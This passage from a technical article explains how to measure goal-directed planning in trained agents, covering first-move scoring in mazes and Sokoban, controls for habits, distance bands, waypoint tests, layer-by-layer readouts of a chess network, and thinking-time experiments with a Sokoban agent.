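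The same planner reaches the goal in six blocks from any of these starts if it is given a series of nearby targets along the curve instead of the final goal. A longer search would also help. From s = −1, a planner looking eleven actions ahead would find end points closer to the goal than its current position.

This planner predicts and compares consequences, yet it would never make a goalward first move from the starts covered by the proof. A low score is therefore not evidence that an agent doesn't plan, because the agent may plan well for the wrong quantity. Reporting direct moves alongside goalward ones helps to reveal such cases.

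Liu and colleagues saw the effect with learned models too. In a simulated task of pushing a block into position, the planner that aimed at the final goal failed 125 of 128 times, and in 100 of those failures it stalled, ending with hardly any movement. With nearby targets it succeeded 89 times, and in every success the error rose noticeably at some point before the end. In a task with a jointed arm, however, none of the failures involved this kind of stalling.

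### What replaces path length in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player's distance from a target is a poor measure of progress because the boxes have to reach the targets. The natural replacement is the number of moves in the shortest remaining solution. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how to compute this with breadth-first search over states, where a state consists of the player's square and the set of squares that hold boxes. Running the search again from the position after each legal first move identifies the goalward moves, which are those that leave a shorter solution.

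Suppose the room in the example maze has no wall. A box stands in the second square of the middle row, the player stands directly to its right, and the target is at the right end of the row. The player has to walk around the box to get behind it (up, left, left, down) and then push right three times, which takes seven moves in all. Going around the bottom is just as short, so up and down are both goalward, although neither moves the box and both take the player away from it. Moving right is not goalward, because the shortest solution from there takes eight moves.

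Moving left pushes the box against the left wall, where the player can never get behind it to push it away, so the level has no solution. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls such positions trap states, and their distance to the goal is infinite. A plain first-move score counts this push and the wasted step to the right as the same kind of error, so the results should separately report the share of first moves that make the level unsolvable.

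One can also count only pushes. Solutions are usually written with plain moves in lower case and pushes in capitals, as *SokoBench* (2026) explains, so both are easy to count. In the example, three pushes remain whether the player first goes up, down or right. The move count is therefore better for scoring first moves, because the push count doesn't distinguish a useful walk from a pointless one.

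The drawback is the amount of computation. A board with thirty free squares and four boxes has about 710,000 possible arrangements of boxes and player. A computer can search that many, but the number grows quickly with the size of the board. *PACE* (2026) uses a solver that detects deadlocks, so it doesn't have to search beyond a position that is already lost.

### Probabilities, ties and illegal moves

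If the agent gives a probability for each move, there are two ways to score its first move. One is to check whether the most probable move is towards the goal. The other is to add up the probabilities of all moves towards the goal and average this sum over the starting positions.

One way to score a first move is to check whether the agent's most probable move is towards the goal. Another is to add up the probabilities of all moves towards the goal. Suppose only up is towards the goal, and the agent assigns 40% to up and 20% to each of the other three moves. The first method gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0.4. If up and right are both towards the goal, and the agent assigns 30% to each and 40% to down, the scores are 0 and 0.6. The first method is better for an agent that will always take its most probable move, while the second is better for an agent that samples its moves and for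 detecting small changes in preference.

Language models that reason in writing before they act are harder to score. The written reasoning has usually determined the move by the time the model names it, so the probability of that move is close to 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore estimates the policy from how often each action occurs over repeated runs.

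When several moves lead towards the goal, any of them should earn full credit. Measures that compare the agent's probabilities with those of an ideal policy can penalise an agent that has made no mistake. For example, if the ideal policy divides its probability equally between up and right, an agent that always goes up differs from it by 0.31 bits on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1 bit.

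Scoring also needs a rule for when the agent prefers several moves equally. Nakamura and Katori choose the tied action with the lowest index, and left has the lowest index of all. An agent with no preferences would then be scored as always moving left. Dividing the credit among the tied moves avoids this.

Some agents can also choose illegal moves. The simplest treatment is to count an attempt to enter a wall as not goalward and to report how often it happens. Deleting illegal moves and rescaling the remaining probabilities adds information about walls that the agent may not have had. In the example maze, a random move is goalward 33% of the time if chosen from all four moves and 59% if chosen from only the legal ones. An agent that has learned only to avoid walls could therefore appear goal-directed if compared with the lower figure.

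### Controls for habits

A habit can still produce a good corrected score. In the example maze, an agent that always tries to go right makes a goalward first move from eight of the twelve starts (67%), which is above the baseline. The table compares this agent, under several controls, with the agent that ignores walls and picks among direct moves. All figures are percentages of goalward first moves over every possible start.

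| Version of the example maze | Chance baseline | Always right | Ignores walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 67 | 79 |
| Goal moved to the bottom left corner | 53 | 0 | 58 |
| Goal removed, moves scored against its old place | 59 | 67 | no target |
| Map reflected left to right | 59 | 0 | 79 |
| Average over all four rotations | 59 | 33 | 79 |
| Irrelevant goal-like object added | 59 | 67 | 79 |

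Moving the goal while holding everything else fixed is the most informative control, because any change in the first move must then come from the goal's position. It works best with pairs of goals for which no single first move leads towards both, such as the right end of the middle row and the bottom left corner when the agent starts from its usual position. If the agent gets credit only when its first move is right for both goals, an agent that always makes the same first move scores zero, while one that makes random legal moves succeeds a quarter of the time. In Sokoban, moving a target requires running the solver again, because the new level may have no solution.

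Swaminathan and colleagues made a related change inside the agent, without changing the maze. Their policy receives a learned direction to the goal as an input, and they altered that direction. Reversing it cut success from 45.8% to 0.2%, and supplying the direction to a wrong goal also reduced success substantially. These policies clearly used the goal information, though the test measured success over whole runs, not first moves.

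Removing the goal tests whether the agent's preference depends on whether a goal is present. An agent following the habit still scores 67%. One that relied on the goal should lose its preference for the old location, but a lower score alone is hard to interpret, because a network that has never seen a maze without a goal may behave erratically.

Rotating or reflecting a maze changes the directions of the correct moves but not the difficulty. A reflection reveals only some directional habits. For instance, flipping the example maze top to bottom would leave the rightward habit's score at 67%. Averaging over all four rotations reveals any habit of moving in a fixed direction, because such a habit then scores the same as choosing randomly among all four moves, which is 33% here.

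Adding an irrelevant object that looks like a goal, such as a key in a maze without a door, tests whether an agent responds to how a goal looks. The object should be off the shortest routes to the real goal, and the report should give how often the first move leads towards the object's location, with and without the object there. Passing this control is not evidence against a fixed habit, because the object would not affect one.

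## Separating results by distance to the goal

A single first-move score averages over near and far starts, so it depends on how many of each the tester chose. This can put two agents in the wrong order, as in this invented example:

| | Near starts | Far starts | All starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Agent B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 275 of 400 (69%) |

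Agent B does better at both distances, yet its pooled score is 11 points lower because three quarters of its starts were far. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The usual significance test would not reveal this problem, since the 95% interval for A's pooled lead is about 5 to 17 points. If near and far starts are weighted equally, A scores 70% and B scores 77.5%, with an interval of about 1 to 14 points for B's lead.

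Testing both agents on the same positions prevents the reversal, but it doesn't make the pooled score much more informative. An agent that scores 70% overall could score 70% at every distance, or 100% near the goal and 40% far from it.

### Choosing bands

The remedy is to group the starts into distance bands and score each band separately. The tester should choose the bands before looking at the results, because someone who tries enough cut-offs will probably find a drop at one of them by luck. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), which tests agents that plan with a learned model, sets goals 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps ahead in a recorded run. But a recorded run can wander or double back, so a goal 100 steps ahead may be much nearer by the shortest path. In a maze with a known map, it is better to base the bands on shortest-path distance.

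Each band also needs its own chance baseline. In the example maze, the baseline is 49% for the six starts one or two moves from the goal and 69% for the six starts farther away, which have fewer legal moves. The agent that always tries to go right scores 67% in both bands, but after correction for chance it scores 0.35 near the goal and −0.09 far from it. Its equal raw scores therefore don't show a steady ability to find the goal.

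The number of starts in each band also matters because it affects the margin of error. B leads A by 5 points on near starts and 10 on far ones, with margins of error of about 5.5 and 11 points. Each lead is smaller than its margin of error, so neither is conclusive on its own, but together they favour B.

Far starts usually differ from near ones in other ways. They tend to come from larger maps, with more walls and turns on the way, and they may have been rarer in training. Researchers can compare near and far starts that match on these features, or fit a regression that includes the features alongside distance. Neither method can separate the effect of distance from that of map size if every far start is in a large map and every near start is in a small one.

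### Same network, different goals

The choice of goals can affect a score more than the choice of network. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a published result for LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how an action will change a scene. A planner uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions before the agent moves. In the TwoRoom task, the agent is a point that moves around two rooms joined by a door. The original paper reports that the agent reaches about 87% of its goals.

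Singh ran the released network on the same fifty episodes with two kinds of goal. The planner reached 42 of 50 goals (84%) when the goal was the agent's position 25 steps later in a recorded run, and 4 of 50 (8%) when it was the target recorded for the whole run. The average starting distance to the goal was about 46 units in the first test and 136 in the second. The planner did worse on the far goals even though it was allowed 150 steps instead of 50.

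The two tests differed in how they chose goals as well as in distance. Singh found a related problem in the original paper's appendix, which describes goals 100 steps ahead and a limit of 150 steps, while the released configuration has goals 25 steps ahead and a limit of 50. The released network scores 14% under the appendix's rules. Only 6,056 of the 10,000 recorded runs are long enough to supply a goal exactly 100 steps ahead, and these are the runs that lasted until the time limit. The policy that generated the data reached its own target in only 91 of them, so choosing far goals also meant choosing runs in which that policy had mostly failed.

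Singh then compared three networks at both distances. The table lists them from least to most accurate at predicting one step ahead and gives the percentage of goals each planner reached.

| Network | 25 steps ahead, limit 50 | 100 steps ahead, limit 50 | 100 steps ahead, limit 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier network | 78 | 54 | 80 |
| Released network | 84 | 12 | 14 |
| Singh's corrected network | 94 | 20 | 26 |
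| Random actions | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The network with the worst predictions was the weakest on near goals and by far the strongest on distant ones. Reweighting the distance bands could give a fair overall ranking for agents A and B, but not here, because which network is better depends on the distance to the goal. With far goals and a limit of 50 steps, the two networks with better predictions tended to overshoot and finished farther from the goal, on average, than random actions did.

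The reversal is large, but its cause is unclear. Each network came from a single training run, and Singh notes that the earlier network took one frame as input while the others took three. Either that difference or the accuracy of the predictions could explain the result.

Singh also used matching to test whether the wall between the rooms caused failures. Goals in the other room are usually farther away, so Singh paired each one with a goal in the same room at nearly the same straight-line distance. Singh published the list of 110 pairs before running the test. A route-finder that knew the true positions reached every goal in the list. The planner reached 79.1% of goals in the same room and 40.0% of those in the other room, a gap of 39 points. Correcting the scale of the actions fed to the network reduced the gap to 13 points. With the corrected network, the planner did 6 points better on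 goals in the other room, a difference small enough to be chance. Matching had ruled out straight-line distance as an explanation for the first gap, but that gap still depended on the particular network and how Singh had run it.

### Reading the curve

Plotting the score for each band gives a curve, which may be flat, fall steadily or drop sharply.

A flat, high curve means the agent chooses its first move as well far from the goal as near it. A planner could produce this curve, but so could a reactive policy trained at every distance, or a habit that happens to suit the maze.

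A steady fall in scores with distance means different things for first moves and for whole runs. Suppose each move has a 95% chance of being right, and a single mistake ends the run. The agent then completes 77% of five-move routes, 60% of ten-move routes, 36% of twenty-move routes and 13% of forty-move routes, although its first-move score is 95% at every distance. If whole-run success falls with distance but the first-move score stays the same, that pattern points to accumulating mistakes rather than special difficulty with distant goals.

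If first moves get worse too, one possible reason is that training gives weaker feedback about them. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.97. A wrong first move that the agent has to undo adds two steps to the route. This lowers the return by about 0.05 from five moves away, but by only 0.013 from fifty. A difference that small is easily lost among other variation in the return.

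A sharp drop in success beyond the distances used in training suggests that the agent learned only responses to familiar situations, but it may have other causes, such as larger maps that look unfamiliar to the network. Even a system that certainly plans can show this drop. *SAGE* (2026) tested a LeWorldModel planner on pushing a block into position, and its success fell from 89.3% for goals 25 steps ahead to 4.7% for goals 150 steps ahead. With a method that proposes better candidate actions and adds intermediate targets for distant goals, the same learned model reached 94.0% and 64.7% at the same distances. Much of the original drop therefore came from the way the planner searched rather than from the model's predictions.

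*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) measures how quickly success falls with distance using η, the share of an agent's success that remains when the distance to the goal doubles. The paper defines horizon generalization as the ability of a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals to reach distant ones as well.

They treat η = 0.5 as a critical value because an agent's success rates, summed over all distances starting from one at which it always succeeds, have a finite total only if η is below 0.5. Each doubling covers twice as many new distances as the one before, while the success rate is multiplied by η, so the total is infinite if η is 0.5 or more. An agent with an infinite total can still be unreliable far away. With η = 0.8, its success rate falls to 33% after five doublings.

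In a simple navigation task, Myers and colleagues measured an η of about 0.8 for the best method and about 0.5 for several others. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Every method succeeded less often on the more distant goals, but some kept much more of their success than others.

### When distance changes the goal

A score can also fall with distance because the agent starts to pursue something else. The best-studied case is Langosco and colleagues' maze network. When the cheese is outside the 5×5 corner region used in training, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines what determines where it goes, and two of its authors, Peli and Alex, discuss the statistics further in an Alignment Forum post.

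These mazes have no loops, so there is one shortest path to the cheese and one to the corner. The paths often overlap at first and then split at what the researchers call the decision square. The agent's moves show which goal it is pursuing only from that square on. The researchers ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes where the cheese was in the training region, which left 5,239. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

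To find out what predicted this result, the researchers used logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Most of the eleven candidate measurements were distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner, both in a straight line and along the path. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, so a useful measurement has to do better.

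Six of the eleven did. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help predict whether the network reached the cheese, whichever way the researchers measured it. They settled on three distances whose effects seemed stable: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the path distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three had negative weights, so the network was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger.

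| Distances in the regression | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4 |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9 |
| Without decision square to cheese, along the path | 81.9 |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7 |
| Cheese to corner only | 77.3 |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4 |

The dispute was about how to interpret the weights. An earlier version of the analysis, in a forum post also called *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, correctly predicted 83.3% of results using four features. One of them, the distance from the decision square to the corner, had a weight with an unexpected sign. Dan Braun commented that weights can be misleading when predictors are correlated, and may even have the wrong sign.

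The concern was reasonable. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, which makes the variance of each weight more than four times what it would be if the distances were unrelated. Peli and Alex responded by repeating the regression with many different splits of the data and 200 random subsets of the variables. The weights of these two distances never changed sign across the subsets. The fourth feature did not hold up, and they now regard its effect as a statistical artifact. (The paper prints one of the stable weights as +0.523 where the forum post has −0.523. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's text says that the sign never changed.)

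Leaving out either distance lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, but leaving out both lowers it by five. The closeness of the cheese clearly helps to predict the choice, but either distance can largely replace the other, so the stable signs do not show that both matter. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance made no difference. The researchers also fitted the regression to thirteen networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, including the original. The path distance had a negative weight in all thirteen, while the straight-line distance had a negative weight in nine, zero in three and a positive weight in one.

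Editing the mazes gives better evidence. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the network became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move from the decision square, because a longer path also gives the agent more chances to go wrong later. The drop is strong evidence that path distance affects the choice. Edits that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make, and Peli and Alex describe their results as mixed.

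An agent that weighed two fixed rewards, discounting each for the time it takes to reach, would care only about path length. If straight-line distance does matter, the network is not simply doing this. Peli and Alex think the network is better described as having several preferences that become stronger in situations like those in which training rewarded them. This would fit the importance of the distance from the cheese to the corner, which was always short in training. They acknowledge that some simple utility function might still explain the behaviour.

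When the cheese is far away, this network often finds its way to the corner instead, so a falling curve for the cheese does not show that it is worse at navigating to distant places. Scoring the move at the decision square against both goals in each distance band would distinguish a change of goal from a failure to navigate.

### Replacing a far goal with a waypoint

Near and far starts are different places, so even carefully matched distance bands compare different situations. Waypoint substitution avoids this by leaving the agent where it is and changing only the target. The tester records the policy's action with the far goal as its target, then again with a point on the shortest path to that goal as its target. In the example maze, the top of the third column is halfway along the route from the usual start, and the correct first move is up for both targets. If a policy goes up for the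 waypoint but not for the goal, the more distant target caused the error.

Myers and colleagues call a policy planning-invariant if the substitution makes no difference:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

Here g is the goal and w is the waypoint that a planner would choose on the way to it. They prove that, under certain conditions, planning invariance leads to horizon generalization. Suppose a planning-invariant policy makes a best move towards any target up to nine moves away, wherever it starts. For a goal eighteen moves away, there is a waypoint nine moves away on a shortest path. The policy makes a best move towards the waypoint, which is also a best move towards the goal. Because the policy is planning-invariant, it makes the same move when given the goal itself. It therefore makes a best move towards any target up to eighteen moves away, and the same argument extends this to thirty-six,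 seventy-two and so on.

The argument fails if the policy makes mistakes on nearby targets. A policy that moves at random is perfectly planning-invariant, since it ignores its target, but it is bad at reaching goals at every distance.

In October 2026, Swaminathan and colleagues reported a waypoint test on three trained policies that steer a point through a maze, with 20,000 start-goal pairs per policy. They replaced each goal with the midpoint of a shortest path or, as a control, with a point off the path at the same distance from the start. The policy's action aligned with an optimal first move in 95.2% of cases with the midpoint and 41.9% with the control.

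An action counts as "aligned" if it is within 90 degrees of an optimal first move, which is a lenient standard because a random direction would pass about half the time. Comparing the action for the substitute target with the action for the original goal measures invariance more directly. The average cosine between them was 0.789 for the midpoint and −0.072 for the control, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The policies therefore mostly chose a similar, though not identical, direction when the substitute was on the route.

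These policies passed without planning when choosing actions. Swaminathan and colleagues used waypoints to collect experience during training, but the finished policy receives only the agent's state and the learned direction and distance to its target. An earlier paper on this kind of policy, *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attributes planning invariance to the learned representation, with no planner involved.

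Myers and colleagues' proof shows how this can work. Their policy has learned to estimate the distance to the goal after each possible action, and it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The estimates obey the triangle inequality, so the estimated distance to a goal is never greater than the estimated distance to a waypoint plus the estimated distance from there to the goal. In the example maze, such a policy could learn that the goal is five moves away after going up and seven after going down. It would then go up without working out a route or predicting where it will be two moves later, because it has already learned in training what a planner would have to compute.

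An agent that acts from habit can also pass the waypoint test. The agent that always starts by going up in the example maze makes the same move for the goal and for the waypoint. Moving the target off the path exposes this habit, but not a policy that uses learned distances, because it responds correctly to the new target.

Some planners fail the planning invariance test. Liu and colleagues' planner on a parabola, for example, stalls when it aims at the final goal but not when it aims at a nearby point. Planning invariance therefore measures whether a policy would benefit from being given waypoints. A policy may do well without them either because it plans well or because it doesn't need to plan, while a planner that looks only a few moves ahead may rely on them heavily.

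## Measuring the policy at each computation step

First-move scores and waypoint tests use only the move an agent finally makes. Two agents may both go up at the start of the example maze even though one favoured up throughout its computation and the other favoured right, into the wall, until shortly before it acted. To detect this difference, an experimenter has to recover the agent's action probabilities before it finishes computing, or vary how much it computes and see whether its move changes.

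An intermediate readout applies the output head to an unfinished state to get the action probabilities at that step. A few networks have an action head at every depth, so an experimenter can read their early action probabilities directly. Thinking steps give the agent extra processing before its first action takes effect.

### What to record

All three procedures can produce a list of action probabilities for each computation step. Here is such a list for an invented agent at the usual start of the example maze, where the only move towards the goal is up.

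| Step | Up | Down | Left | Right | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from step 4 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0 |

The probability of moving towards the goal rises from 0.15 to 0.70, and the most likely move changes only once, from right to up between steps 2 and 3. Averaging this probability over many starting positions gives the goalward share at each step. The chance baseline is the same at every step because the positions don't change.

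Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability across moves, with a maximum of 2 bits for four moves. Here it rises before it falls, because at step 2 the agent is shifting from one preferred move to another. Low entropy doesn't mean the agent is right, since entropy is lower at step 1, when the agent favors a wrong move, than at step 3. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each step's policy and the final one. This doesn't measure correctness either, because it falls to zero even when the final policy favors a bad move.

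Averages over positions can hide most of the changes between steps. If the share of first moves towards the goal rises from 60% to 65%, the agent may have corrected 5 positions in a hundred and made none worse, or corrected 20 and made 15 worse. Reporting both counts distinguishes these cases. Counting a position as solved if the agent had the right move at any step can inflate the result, because more steps give more chances to be right by luck. An agent that picked independently at random among four moves at each of four steps would choose the single correct move at least once in 68% of positions.

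Ideally, a study would report these figures separately for each distance band. If the agent chooses the right first move at computation step 1 for nearby goals but only at step 4 for distant ones, the extra computation matters for long routes. No published study seems to split first moves by both distance and computation step.

### Applying the output head early

Intermediate readouts are hard to interpret because the head learned to read the network's state only at the end of its computation. In a DRC agent, the head receives the memory only after the last tick of a turn, so training never rewards the network for making its memory readable after the first tick. If an early readout gives every move about the same probability, the network may have no preference yet, or it may have one in a form the head cannot use.

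A confident early readout can also mislead, because the head has its own constants, which may favour some moves regardless of the state. A readout that always favoured right would score 67% in the example maze, so the controls for habits, such as moving the goal or rotating the maze, are needed at every step, not just the last.

In many networks, each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Early and late states therefore use roughly the same coordinates, which makes early readouts more trustworthy. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist used this property to read language models layer by layer, and called the method the logit lens. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts it to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network has fifteen layers.

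Leela needed an adaptation because it rescales the running total after every addition. Each layer has two halves: an attention part, which moves information between squares of the board, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Each half computes

h′ = Norm(αh + F(h)),

where h is the running total, F(h) is what that half contributes, α is a constant and Norm is the rescaling. To read the policy after layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set F to zero in every later layer but kept the rescaling, so that the state reached the head in something like its usual form. They also removed the constants that the later layers would have added. Keeping the constants that belong to the rescaling changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so the results do not hang on that choice.

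The alternative is to train a separate readout for each step, usually a linear map that translates the unfinished state into a form the head can use. This can correct a mismatch in coordinates, but the result depends on what the readout is trained to predict. The Tuned Lens, a version for language models, is trained to reproduce the final output. Sandmann and colleagues object that this training penalises every disagreement with the final output, when those disagreements may be what the experimenter wants to see.

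Training the readout on the correct move creates a different problem, because the readout may compute the answer itself. In an extreme case, a readout big enough to solve mazes would score 100% from the raw map. A sensible check is to train the same readout on the encoded maze before the first computation step, and to credit the network only with the accuracy that later steps add. Reporting the untrained readout is also useful, because the two readouts fail in different ways.

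### A chess network, layer by layer

Leela normally combines its network with a search through future positions. Sandmann and colleagues studied the network's own choice of move, without the search. They treated the readouts from the encoded input and the fifteen layers (numbered 0 to 14) as sixteen separate players, and had them play one another from 200 standard openings. They also let the readouts play on the public chess site Lichess. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent.

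| Readout after | Tournament, top move | Tournament, sampled moves | Lichess, rapid games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded input | 351 | 46 | 492 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 810 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 872 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 876 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1065 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1119 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (final) | 2268 | 1367 | 2237 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until about layer 10, and then climbs steeply. When each player makes its top move, the last three layers account for 1,151 of the 1,917 points gained. During the plateau, the network may make little progress, or it may gather information that the head cannot yet decode. The second explanation is plausible because researchers have found look-ahead in this network's middle layers.

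The readouts approach the final choice unevenly. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking on 10,000 positions from recorded games. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of moves, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. τ was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, then rose sharply. Restricting the comparison to moves that some layer had placed in its top five made almost no difference, so the low values do not come from the order of weak moves. Typical entropy, meanwhile, stayed roughly constant.

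Constant entropy with changing rankings means that the network shifts probability from some moves to others. If it were growing more confident in an early favourite, entropy would fall and the rankings would agree across layers. In one puzzle, the readouts favoured queen moves at the input, greedy captures in the early layers, forcing checks by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12 and the correct knight sacrifice at the final layer. This counts against the simplest kind of stepwise refinement, in which a good first guess gets stronger, but is consistent with refinement in which successive layers apply better rules of thumb.

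Later layers can also lose a correct solution. The full network solves 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles, but an intermediate layer solves some of the puzzles that the full network fails. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. The results of their steering experiment imply that forgotten puzzles account for roughly 450 of the network's about 1,140 failures.

With sixteen readouts, a few correct answers will be luck, but several findings suggest that luck is not the main cause. Sacrifices occur in 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones, a pattern too regular to be mostly luck. Sandmann and colleagues also studied a larger collection of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, filtered to favour positions that need look-ahead. They required the network to give more than half its probability to each later move of the solution once the earlier ones were on the board. In 63.4% of these puzzles,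 the solution survives as far as the last attention part, so the final feed-forward part is usually what overrides it. In 97.0%, the part of the network that estimates winning chances rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

They attribute the errors to late layers favouring safe play. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change features such as king safety, weighting each move by its probability. Later layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and less on attacking the opponent's. To test whether this caused the errors, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of puzzles solved rose to 92.4%, well above the result with random shifts, and the network solved 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten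 puzzles.

The test supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. With the same push, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the push does more than uncover answers the network had already found. Puzzles reward sacrifices, and a network that plays more boldly will find more of them. In ordinary play, the final layer is far stronger than the one before it.

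An agent can prefer the right first move at an earlier step and still end on a wrong one. A low final score in some class of positions is therefore a reason to check the earlier steps before concluding that the agent never found the right move. The intermediate layer doesn't necessarily show the agent's "real" preference, since the same network produced both the sacrifice and the later preference for safety.

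### Watching a recurrent state settle

Some experiments track the network's internal state instead of its policy. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) trained a small recurrent network, based on the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, to reach goals in mazes whose doors open and close. One maze has four rooms and four doors, with one door closed at a time. On each turn there is a 5% chance that the closed door opens and a different one closes. The other maze has a new random layout in each episode, with five doors that open and close independently. In both mazes, the trained agents reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, by routes close to the shortest possible.

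Dang and Rawlinson compared two versions of a recurrent agent. One carried its recurrent state over from the end of the previous turn, and the other began each turn from a random state. At each computation step, they measured the mean squared difference between the current state and the state at the end of the same turn. In the version that carried its state over, this difference was smaller at the early steps, and in the random mazes the remaining difference also shrank faster. The difference was larger when a door had just changed, but this had less effect than whether the state was carried over.

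These results are consistent with the network storing a route, reusing it on the next turn and revising it when a door closes, but they could also have other explanations. If the state changes slowly, it will start each turn close to where it ends, whatever it contains, because it starts where it stopped on the previous turn. The distance must also reach zero at the last step, where the final state is compared with itself. Even a state that drifted at random would approach its end point, with the squared distance falling linearly on average. Running the network for extra steps would show whether its state had stopped changing.

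Dang and Rawlinson note that many door changes in the door comparison leave the shortest route unchanged, so averaging over all changes dilutes the effect. A more important problem for measuring first moves is that a large change in the state may not alter the chosen action, while a small one can reverse it. This agent's output head estimates the value of each move, so one could apply it after every computation step and record when the preferred move switches. Comparing doors that block the current route with doors that don't would show whether the agent revises its move when it needs to.

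### Thinking time in Sokoban

Adding thinking steps avoids much of the readout problem, because the agent completes every turn normally and the head receives the kind of state it was trained on. But the memory starts each level empty, so extra turns may help simply by filling it. Long waits also put the network in states that were rare in training. One could test the first possibility by showing the agent a different level while it waits. If the benefit remained, it could not come from computation about the current level.

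Guez and colleagues introduced the experiment in 2019 and found that the DRC agent solved more Sokoban levels when it had to wait at the start. They treated this as one of the behavioural signs of planning. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond sixteen. At three ticks per step, six steps add eighteen ticks and sixteen add forty-eight.

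Levels that the agent needed more thinking steps to solve also tended to have longer optimal solutions. This is the closest Sokoban result to a split by distance, but it covers whole levels rather than first moves. The number of thinking steps needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve the level. The network therefore probably doesn't work like A*, but it could still use one of many other kinds of search.

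The extra time seems to help by making the agent less greedy. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. On these levels, the agent without thinking time placed its first box on a target about four moves too early, and much earlier than on the average level. In Sokoban, a box that reaches a target early may block the others. With six thinking steps, the agent placed its first boxes later.

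Without forced thinking, the agent takes more than six moves on average to place its first box. By then it has had the equivalent of six thinking steps, though it had to move during them. This suggests that waiting does more than prevent a blunder in the opening moves, before the network has had time to process the board. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent uses the extra time to form a more complete solution, which changes its later moves.

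Taufeeque and colleagues also tracked the gain during training, measuring it as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. They call this difference the "planning effect", although it shows only that waiting helps. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the agent learns when to stop and think on medium levels, so forced waiting helps less.

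Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage so that the network could run on boards larger than those in training, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every board up to 15 squares on a side but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had.

### Pacing as a way to gain time

The DRC agent sometimes walks in a small circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though training penalizes every step. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent does this to gain processing time before it makes a push it cannot undo.

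The rewards make this plausible. Stepping aside and back reduces the total reward by 0.2, while finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring discounting, the detour increases the expected total if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points.

Most of these cycles begin within the first five moves. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues also waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and made it stand still for the same number of turns. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for thirty moves or more, which is as long as a typical solution. Evidently the extra time mattered more than the walking. The plans that probes decoded from the network also improved faster during cycles than at matched moments outside them.

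Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents that could stand still, at a smaller penalty than for moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the agents stood still more, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including standing still, stayed about the same. This is expected if most pacing is a substitute for waiting. The comparison is imperfect because the share of levels solved fell from about 70% to about 60%, a difference the researchers treat as small.

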